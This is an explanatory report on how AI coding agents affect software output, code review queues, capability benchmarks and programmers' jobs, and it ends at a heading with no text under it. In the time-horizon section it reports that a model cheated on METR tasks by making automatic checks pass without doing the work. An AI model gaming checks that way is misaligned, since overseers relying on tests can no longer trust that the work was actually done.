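Amdahl's law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job. It takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps less than people expect, because some steps have to wait for others. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes *S* times faster:

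*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a developer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, so *p* is 25%. A tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts the 10 hours to one. The week's work now takes 31 hours, so the developer is 1.29 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the other 30 hours would remain, so the developer could be at most 1.33 times as fast. A tool that made coding a hundred times faster, rather than ten, would save only another 54 minutes a week.

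A share of 25% is realistic. The consulting firm Bain estimates that writing and testing code makes up 25–35% of the work of producing software, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Dubach concludes that doubling coding speed would make the whole process 15–25% faster, but the formula gives 14–21%. An earlier Bain survey of 199 people, described in Transformer's *AI coding tools are quietly reshaping software development*, fits the formula better. Coding took up half of the developers' time and became about 30% more efficient, so the formula predicts an overall gain of 13%, and Bain reported 10–15%.

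Amdahl's law assumes that the other 30 hours stay the same, but AI can change them too. An agent can reduce them by finding the cause of a bug, or add to them by writing more code that somebody has to check. If review takes five of those hours and doubles to ten, the week's work takes 36 hours, and the overall speedup falls from 1.29 times to 1.11 times.

Delays can also grow much faster than the workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which tasks compete for people's attention and sometimes come back for more work. In that model, AI shortens the average task but makes very slow ones more common. Waiting times are sensitive to workload even in the simplest textbook queue. If a reviewer can check 10 pull requests a day and 8 arrive at random times, each takes half a day on average, including the wait. If 9.8 arrive, each takes five days.

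### Finished work at 718 firms

The best evidence on companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by Harvard researchers Chen and Stratton (2026). They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million work events, such as commits, task updates and calendar entries, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

Firms adopted AI tools at different dates, so Chen and Stratton could compare each adopter with firms that hadn't adopted them yet. Suppose one firm starts using agents and its pull requests rise from 100 a week to 130, while those at a similar firm without agents rise from 100 to 110. The estimated effect of agents is then 20 extra pull requests a week. This assumes that pull requests would have grown equally at both firms without agents. Chen and Stratton defend the assumption by pointing out that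 security checks, legal approval and pilots take some firms much longer than others, for reasons that probably have little to do with their growth. The estimates would be too high if firms that were about to speed up anyway also adopted agents first.

| Measure | Effect of AI assistants | Effect of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
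| Completed work items | No clear change | No clear change; a gain above 12% is unlikely |

For assistants, only the rise in commits was statistically significant. All three code measures rose significantly with agents.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. A Jira issue counts as resolved once its code is in use, and an "epic" is a whole project or feature. The numbers of resolved issues and finished epics both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was distinguishable from zero. To check whether firms had taken on bigger tasks, which these counts would miss, the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average predicted time didn't change.

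Agents may still have increased output despite these results. If they make coding 30% faster and coding is a quarter of the job, Amdahl's law predicts an overall gain of 6%, which this study could easily miss. Even if coding is 35% of the job, the predicted gain is only 9%. Most of the gap between the growth in code and the growth in output would therefore exist even if nothing else had slowed down.

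Code review slowed down. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and that comments per pull request rose by 35%. There were also 23% more pull requests, so the total number of comments rose by about 66%, though AI wrote some of them. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by only 14%.

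Jellyfish suggested other explanations when it announced an early version of the study. Engineers may spend the time they save on extra tests or tidying old code, and cautious companies may give AI only low-priority work. Counting finished features would miss much of this. But extra testing should leave reviewers with fewer problems to send back, and in the final data they sent back more.

Chen and Stratton also looked for changes in employment. They measured each firm's total staff from LinkedIn profiles and its number of engineers from activity in Jellyfish, and found no significant change in either after firms adopted agents. The estimate for total staff rules out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so agents could have eliminated one in eight engineering jobs at these firms without the study detecting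 it.

### From code to releases to users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found larger gains among individual developers, but these gains also shrank between writing code and releasing it. Many developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

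Agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases (published versions of a program) by only 20%. Code completion increased lines by 228% and releases by 10%. These effects are much larger than those Chen and Stratton found, partly because a company's average includes employees who rarely use the tools. Developers may also pick up a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would inflate the estimates. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and running the same analysis on tools that don't use AI.

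Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by treating software production as a chain of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with more work, such as review. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and people put in the same effort as before, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

*G* = (*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + 1 − *θ*)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

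Here *θ* is how much the next stage depends on the previous one. If 1% more code leads to 0.5% more finished work, *θ* is 0.5. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. When *σ* is zero, extra code can't make up for it at all, and when *σ* is above one, it does so fairly well. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25. With that value and a *θ* of 0.5, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by 26%. The real limit is probably higher, because developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time checking it.

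Even when developers release more software, people may not use it. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps on four marketplaces. Since mid-2025 the number has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and slightly on Google Play, but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. A growing share of them failed to attract even a modest audience, either because the extra apps were poor or because people had trouble finding them, and it isn't clear from the data which. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own staff or for business customers.

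### Longer queues

Companies that sell tools to engineering teams report even longer review delays. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* compares the results with those of the year before:

| Change that Faros associates with AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +34% |
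| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16% |
| Median time in review | +91% | +441% |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |

The two editions cover different numbers of teams, so some of the difference may come from differences in the sample. Faros also found that developers completed 66% more epics each, a much bigger gain in finished work than Chen and Stratton's estimates allow. Chen and Stratton's result is probably more reliable because they had a clear comparison group and checked whether tasks had changed in size. Both sources found that review takes longer.

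LinearB, another company that measures engineering teams, studied 2.7 million pull requests. Agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish news report. Even at the best-performing organizations, 79% of agents' pull requests merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. At weaker organizations, only 37% of agents' pull requests merged. One reason may be that an agent's change often has no clear owner who would press a colleague to review it.

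Testing is also under strain. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites figures from CircleCI, which runs automated checks for software teams. Across 28 million workflows, runs rose by 59%, but for the median team, runs on the main branch, which holds the accepted version of a program, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. These companies all sell products meant to fix such problems, so they benefit from reporting them.

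Some projects have handled far more pull requests without such long delays. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, studied vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running AI models. vLLM merged 38 pull requests a month in 2023 and an average of 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026. In the later period, half still merged within about a day, though the slowest tenth took more than two weeks. But the number of contributors grew by about ten a month throughout, which probably gave the project more reviewers too, and most companies can't add people that quickly.

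### Quality and security

Several studies suggest that AI-written code does have more problems, so longer reviews may not be just an overreaction to unfamiliar code. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) looked at 441 projects, some of which had files telling AI tools which rules and coding standards to follow. Adopting agents led to 28–38% more commits whether or not a project had such files. But among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in those without the files and 27% in those with them. Warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults also rose 1.7 times as much without the files as with them.

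The files may not explain the whole difference. Teams that write down their standards are probably more careful in other ways, and nearly three-quarters of the files never changed after someone added them. Still, the difference suggests that complexity depends partly on how a team uses agents.

A Linux Foundation report found that AI cut the time spent writing code by 52%, according to TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time*. In the same report, open-source maintainers described a quarter of pull requests as low-quality "AI slop". Only 61% of respondents said they reviewed code in detail before submitting it, so many leave the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers.

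The evidence on faults that reach users is mixed. In its April data, Faros found that incidents (outages and other failures in live software) per pull request had more than tripled. *The AI code quality mirage*, a later Faros update, put that increase at only 14.5%, but monthly incidents had risen by 125%. If both figures cover the same teams, pull requests must have roughly doubled. Each change may have been nearly as safe as before, but teams had more than twice as many incidents, and each took about 26% longer to fix.

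There is less evidence about security, and much of it is old. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that developers with AI had up to a 67% chance of introducing an exploitable weakness, compared with 27% for those without it. That finding uses data from early 2024, before developers had agents that could test their own code. Reviewers seem wary of agents' security work. Li and colleagues cite research showing that agents' security changes wait longer for review and are merged less often than their other changes.

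### When AI reviews AI's code

Companies can have AI review code when people can't keep up. By March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, 80% of the firms Chen and Stratton studied used some AI code review. But AI wrote only 23.3% of review comments, so people were still doing most of the reviewing.

The company that told its developers to double their output went much further. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that its pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level by April 2026, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The company dealt with the difference mainly through automation:

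| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment. Pull requests labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author.

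Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. But these crude measures would miss a fault that customers discover a year later, or code that works but that nobody understands well enough to change. When Anthropic tested automated review on its own past changes, the AI reviewers also missed most of the bugs that had slipped past its engineers.

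Human review of agents' code was often limited even before companies automated it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes research on 25,264 pull requests that agents wrote on GitHub between May and July 2025. For 78.9% of them, one developer did the reviewing and any fixing. These were merged about as often as those that involved several people (81.2% versus 80.3%). The data don't show whether involving more people made the code better.

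### Whether the bottleneck will pass

Some researchers think firms just need time to reorganize. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* discusses whether the loss between code and finished software comes from a basic limit of software engineering or from organizations not yet adapting to agents. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a J-curve among American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI between 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell before it rose, and the losses were concentrated in older businesses. Software firms may follow a similar path, although coding agents are cheaper to install than robots and factory systems.

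If output has lagged behind code because firms have yet to reorganize, it should catch up as they gain experience. At the company with the doubling target, developers' gains in pull requests did grow over nine months, and they were 44% in projects begun since 2022 but 12% in older ones. That fits the J-curve. But the researchers counted pull requests, which agents make easy to produce, and the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers, who didn't get any faster. Faros' data also doesn't show review times recovering between 2025 and 2026.

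Better tools have helped somewhat. In Demirer and colleagues' data, completion raised releases by 10%, and completion combined with both kinds of agent raised them by 30%. But the corresponding gains in commits were about 40% and 180%, so a smaller fraction of the added code reached users. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks, and Chen and Stratton think that better code could shrink the review problem. Their data end in March 2026, so they can't show whether newer models have done this.

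Amdahl's law suggests that making agents write code even faster would speed up development very little, but having them do more of the other work could speed it up a lot. If AI made 60% of the job ten times faster, instead of 25%, the whole job would become 2.17 times as fast. Automated review, testing and bug-finding all give AI more of the job, so the review bottleneck will probably ease. But each also removes a point at which a person would have noticed a mistake, and companies have so far measured the time this saves much better than the faults it lets through.

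## What heavy use in coding shows about AI capability

Agents can now finish some programming projects that would take a small team a year, but people still make most of the decisions about what to build. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much of the job it can do, because people choose which tasks to give it and often correct its work. Tests of agents working alone are a better guide, though some are too easy to measure what the newest models can do.

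### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take or what would count as finished, while execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run.

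On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the booking-site repair, the developer might decide that the site should count calendar dates, while the agent decides where to put the new calculation and how to write the test. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts and Claude took about ten actions after each, or about 16 when it also made most of the planning decisions.

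These percentages show who made the decisions, not who could have made them. A developer who tells Claude which repair to make doesn't find out whether Claude would have chosen the same one. The percentages also give a choice that shapes the whole program the same weight as the choice of a file name.

Claude also judged whether each session succeeded. Anthropic calls a success verified if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained at least one concrete sign of it, such as passing tests, a commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Claude rated each user from novice to expert at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. By this standard, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert on a script for reconciling accounts, because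 they know exactly which rules it has to follow.

Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These rates are low partly because the standard is strict. If Claude explains a program's behavior and the developer leaves satisfied, there may be no test or commit to show that the session succeeded. Including partial successes, the rates were 77% for novices and 91 to 92% for the others. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices abandoned it without any code, compared with 5 to 7% of everyone else.

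Anthropic compared sessions that were similar in kind, value, date and subject, so experts' choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the same model rated both the user's skill and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went badly for other reasons could have made the user look less skilled. If the gap is real, some of what looks like AI capability in usage figures is the user's skill.

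Sessions spent repairing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total over the seven months. Agents may have been making fewer mistakes or correcting them before the session ended, or other uses may simply have grown faster. If the number of repair sessions had stayed the same, a 74% rise in all sessions would have cut their share to 19%, and Claude Code's revenue more than doubled in three months of that period. Anthropic's estimates of what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace are better evidence that people were handing over bigger jobs. The average rose by 27%, and it rose by about a third or more for each of building, operating and repairing software, so a change in the mix of work can't explain the whole increase. Anthropic warns that the price estimates are coarse.

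The study leaves out sessions in which another program runs Claude Code automatically, which are a substantial share of its use. People presumably make fewer decisions in those sessions, so their shares of decisions across all use of Claude Code are probably lower than 70% and 20%. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone kept the code. The average of 20 hours a week per user is the time Claude Code was running, including when nobody was watching it.

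### Time horizons

To find out what agents can do without a person steering, METR measures time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the time *t* that the task takes a person:

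*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

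A 50% chance of success is an average over tasks, and an agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They have since become much longer and much harder to measure:

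| Model | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| o3 (2025) | About 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating |

METR's estimate of the length of task Opus 4.6 can complete had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

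GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated, which for an agent can mean making the automatic check pass without doing the work. Its time horizon was about 11 hours with the runs where it cheated counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considers none of these numbers robust. Counting cheating as failure is closest to what an employer would care about, but it may be too harsh, since an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

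METR released a new version of its time horizon plot in November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, and gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier version. The results were worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

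### From tests to real projects

METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a new hire or freelancer with little background, so an agent with a 12-hour time horizon can't necessarily do 12 hours of an employee's work. Somebody who has maintained the booking site for years might fix the night count in 20 minutes, but if a freelancer who has never seen the code needs three hours, METR would call it a three-hour task. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

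The same problem affects SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports, which counts a fix as correct if the project's tests pass. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the passing pull requests for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. METR (2026) describes this result as puzzling, since price should roughly follow the hours a person would need.

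Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with records of work delegated to agents inside AI companies. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment by Naam for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR's researchers and some forecasters had expected a gap, because experts who know a project work faster than METR's testers, but only of about tenfold at most.

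Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work. That is fair if people use them to predict what an employee can hand over today. But the company records are also imperfect, because researchers choose what to delegate and may choose harder tasks as the models improve. The gap between the charts and the records also depends on the success rate used. OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, so the length of task they could finish alone was around two hours at a 50% success rate, but only about a quarter of an hour at 80%.

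### Two large rewrites

In 2026, engineers used agents to rewrite two large programs in a different programming language, and published accounts of what it took. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes moving its 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program that a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The move took 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

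Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate each pattern of Zig code, and tried the resulting guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and at that point none of the code compiled. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time was spent getting the program to pass its tests and cleaning up the code.

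Sumner mostly corrected the process and left the code to the agents. Early on, agents were disrupting one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands that caused this. Later, agents began writing workarounds with long comments to justify them, and Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

The change added just over a million lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read three lines a second for eight hours a day. He read a lot of the code, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real faults, and otherwise relied on a test suite with more than a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Rust version. The tests still missed 19 faults, all since fixed. One came from an instruction inside a debugging check. Zig runs such instructions in every version of a program,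 but Rust drops the whole check from the version that users get, so a feature that worked in testing broke in that version.

The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and that the company would never have put that much work into it. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that wasn't yet public, so Anthropic had a strong reason to present the project well. But Claude Code has run on the new Bun since June, which Anthropic probably wouldn't have allowed if the project had failed.

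GitHub moved the program that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Its engineer Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of that size wasn't affordable before agents. The migration took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). No one read all 800,000 lines. The tokens cost roughly $120,000, or about 15 cents a line excluding salaries, which is close to the figure for Bun. In its publicity, GitHub credited "just one engineer and a team of agents", but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other products.

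These projects are strong evidence that agents can carry out very large pieces of work under supervision. They don't show that agents have a time horizon of several years, because much of a translation splits into smaller jobs, and METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. The Bun files had to work together, so the project was harder than 1,448 separate exercises. But nobody had to decide what the program should do, because the old version already defined that.

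Agents have had more trouble when they started without an existing program to copy. In one experiment, Cursor's agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines (Buntz, 2026, *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*). It could display Google's home page, but it had many bugs and borrowed from existing software, including the browser engine Servo. A Servo maintainer called the design uniquely bad and said it could never support a real browser engine.

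People who stay closely involved can get better results on new software. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers directing Codex who started with no human-written code, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and ended up with about a million lines of code.

### Why use and capability come apart

Heavy and light users often have the same models. OpenAI's staff run many more agents at once than its business customers do, and habit and the staff's unlimited tokens probably explain part of that difference. In Anthropic's session study, Claude took about 12 actions per prompt from experts and about five per prompt from novices. Even Sumner, who works at an AI company, didn't expect the Bun rewrite to succeed at first.

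Limited review capacity and low trust also reduce how much developers use AI. A team that already has more pull requests than it can review gains little from an agent that writes more, even if the code is good. Few developers trust AI with important decisions, some with good reason, but those who never delegate such decisions don't find out whether the agent would have got them right. AI's share of the code can therefore be well below what the models could write.

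The share of code that AI writes can also make AI look more capable than it is. Suppose an agent writes 900 lines on Monday, mostly forms and routine tests, and the developer spends the other four days fixing a bug that takes 100 difficult lines. AI has written 90% of the week's code, but the developer has done most of the work. Throwaway scripts and lines that an agent rewrites on a person's instructions raise the share further.

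AI could write most of the code whether agents can do far more than people ask or need constant help. The other evidence suggests that each is true for some kinds of work. Agents could probably take on many more large, well-tested projects like the rewrites, but they are much further from doing a whole programming job, including the parts that nobody has written down. Even at Anthropic, where staff have unreleased models, METR found in November 2026 that people remained in control of the research and used AI largely as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

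### Whether other work will follow

Anthropic suggests that Claude Code may preview where other office work is going. That depends on how similar the work is to software development, which suits AI especially well in several ways.

A coding agent can often test its work within minutes, see that it failed and try again. AI companies also use tests in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, so there must be a way to recognise success. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Mistakes in code are also easy to undo before release, because a developer can discard the branch.

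Code is text, and programmers have published a great deal of it, often along with the bugs and their fixes. Models have done much worse at work that isn't text. METR found that models' time horizons were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

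The people who build AI are programmers. They use their own tools all day and can quickly tell good answers from bad ones. AI companies employ far fewer accountants or nurses who could do the same for their professions.

The best argument that other work will follow software is that AI may only be behind in those fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. A time horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach today's software level in about two years if it doubled every four months, or in three to four years if it doubled every seven. On this view, occupations are affected in order of how far behind they started, with software first.

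Coding is also useful for work outside software. A lawyer can have an agent write a program that searches a folder of contracts for missing clauses. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions over the seven months Anthropic studied, and management, sales and legal workers were among the fastest-growing groups outside software. In sessions that produced code, people in other occupations reached verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers slightly outperformed it.

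That is good evidence that people no longer need to be programmers to get working code, but much weaker evidence that AI can do the rest of their jobs. The lawyer's program found the missing clauses, but someone still had to know which clauses mattered and advise the client. The people in the study had also chosen to use a coding agent, and probably brought it problems that code can solve. Claude could infer the user's occupation in only about 70% of sessions.

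The projection from doubling times also assumes that progress will be just as fast in fields where answers are hard to check during training. METR's new tasks give some reason to doubt this, since models did worse than people at both scoring philosophical arguments and designing tests of AI. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thinks understanding them fully will take much more work. Reinforcement learning could still improve models at such work if companies find reliable ways to grade it. They might use other models as judges, but the results would then depend on how good those judges are.

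Coding is probably a good guide to what AI can do in the parts of other jobs that produce something checkable, such as reconciling accounts, cleaning data or finding a clause in a contract. It is a poor guide to nursing, or to advice whose quality becomes clear only years later. Most office jobs, like programming, include some work that is easy to check and some that is not. Anthropic found that in coding, people decide what to do and agents work out how, and the same split may well appear in those jobs. Anthropic suggests watching whether users' expertise matters less over time, which would be a sign that models had begun to supply the judgment themselves.

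## What happens to programmers' jobs

More software developers had jobs in the US in early 2026 than ever before, but companies are hiring fewer beginners, probably partly because of AI. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly a fifth after late 2022, while employment of older developers grew. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom explain some of that fall, and economists disagree about how much.

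Any effect of AI on jobs should show up early in programming. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) use programming as their test case in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* because AI's abilities are most advanced there.

### When better tools create jobs

Suppose AI lets programmers produce *g* times as much software per hour, and the price of software falls to match. Customers now pay 1/*g* of the old price, so they buy more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Purchases grow by a factor of *g*<sup>*e*</sup>, and each unit of software takes 1/*g* as much work, so the number of programmers changes by a factor of

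*g*<sup>*e*</sup> / *g* = *g*<sup>*e* − 1</sup>

If programmers become 25% more productive, *g* is 1.25 and the price falls by 20%. With an *e* of 0.5, customers buy 12% more software, and it takes 11% fewer programmers to write it. With an *e* of 1.5, customers buy 40% more and employment rises by 12%. When *e* is exactly 1, employment doesn't change. When the price drops, a hotel that already has a booking site won't buy a second one, but it might order the check-in app it couldn't afford before.

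The formula assumes that customers get the whole saving. A company with little competition can keep some of it as profit, and programmers' pay is only part of what software costs. If the price fell by 11% instead of 20%, an *e* of 1.5 would mean 5% fewer programmers rather than 12% more.

Also, *g* measures finished software, which has grown much less than code at companies that have adopted agents. If output per developer has risen by only 6%, employment should have risen or fallen by about 3%, which is hard to detect in national statistics.

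The economist Bessen argues in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026) that demand for software has been elastic for decades. Inflation-adjusted output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, but total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so companies needed more developers. Since 2022, output per developer has grown by 6.0% a year, up from 3.9%, though Bessen calls three years of data only suggestive.

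If falling prices explained all the growth in output, those rates would put *e* between about 1.5 and 2.3. The true figure is probably lower, because smartphones and online shopping would have increased demand for software even if prices had stayed the same.

Demand can also stop being elastic. Bessen's example is cloth, where machines removed most of the labor during the 19th century, but employment grew for over a century because cheaper cloth sold so much better. By the mid-20th century people had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts no longer attracted many buyers. Bessen thinks software employment could also stop growing if people stop wanting new programs or if companies can produce software with no human labor, but expects neither soon.

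### Counting programmers

By Bessen's count, the US had 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But ADP Research, part of a large payroll company, found fewer developers in January 2024 than in January 2018. Large firms are overrepresented in the ADP records that economists have studied, so growth at small companies could explain some of the difference. The title "computer programmer" has also become less common over decades, and some of the growth in developers may be the same work under a new name.

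*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) avoids the problem of job titles by grouping all the occupations that involve a lot of programming, about 3.7% of US workers. The Decoder reports that employment in this group was still growing, but that its growth rate had nearly halved since ChatGPT's release. Employment can therefore reach a record and still be well below its earlier trend. Crane and Soto found that a slowdown in the industries where coders work didn't explain the change, so something affected coders in particular, though not necessarily AI.

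Two other national studies, one from Denmark and one from the US, found no link between AI and overall employment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Danish study, by Humlum and Vestergaard, matched workers' answers about chatbots to official employment records. It dates from 2025, so it provides little evidence about agents. A national average can also easily miss a change among the youngest workers.

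US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, though the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Employment in the information sector, which includes software publishers, hardly changed (REBusinessOnline, *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*).

Unemployment among technology workers fell from 3.3% in September to 2.8% in October (Higgins, *AI jobs drive employment numbers in tech sector*). Employers posted 272,040 new technology jobs in September, while the number of people in technology occupations fell by about 6,000 (IT Brew, *As AI continues to drive labor market, tech employment numbers are unsteady*). By early December, hiring was well above the previous year's level, and much of the growth was at companies outside the technology sector (CompTIA, *Technology workforce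 grows outside the tech sector*, 2026).

These figures are a poor guide to programming jobs. CompTIA, the industry association that produced them, also counts network and support staff. Postings can rise without more hiring, and generative AI may add to this problem by making it easier for employers to advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. A low unemployment rate also doesn't reflect computer science graduates who gave up and took other work.

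### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

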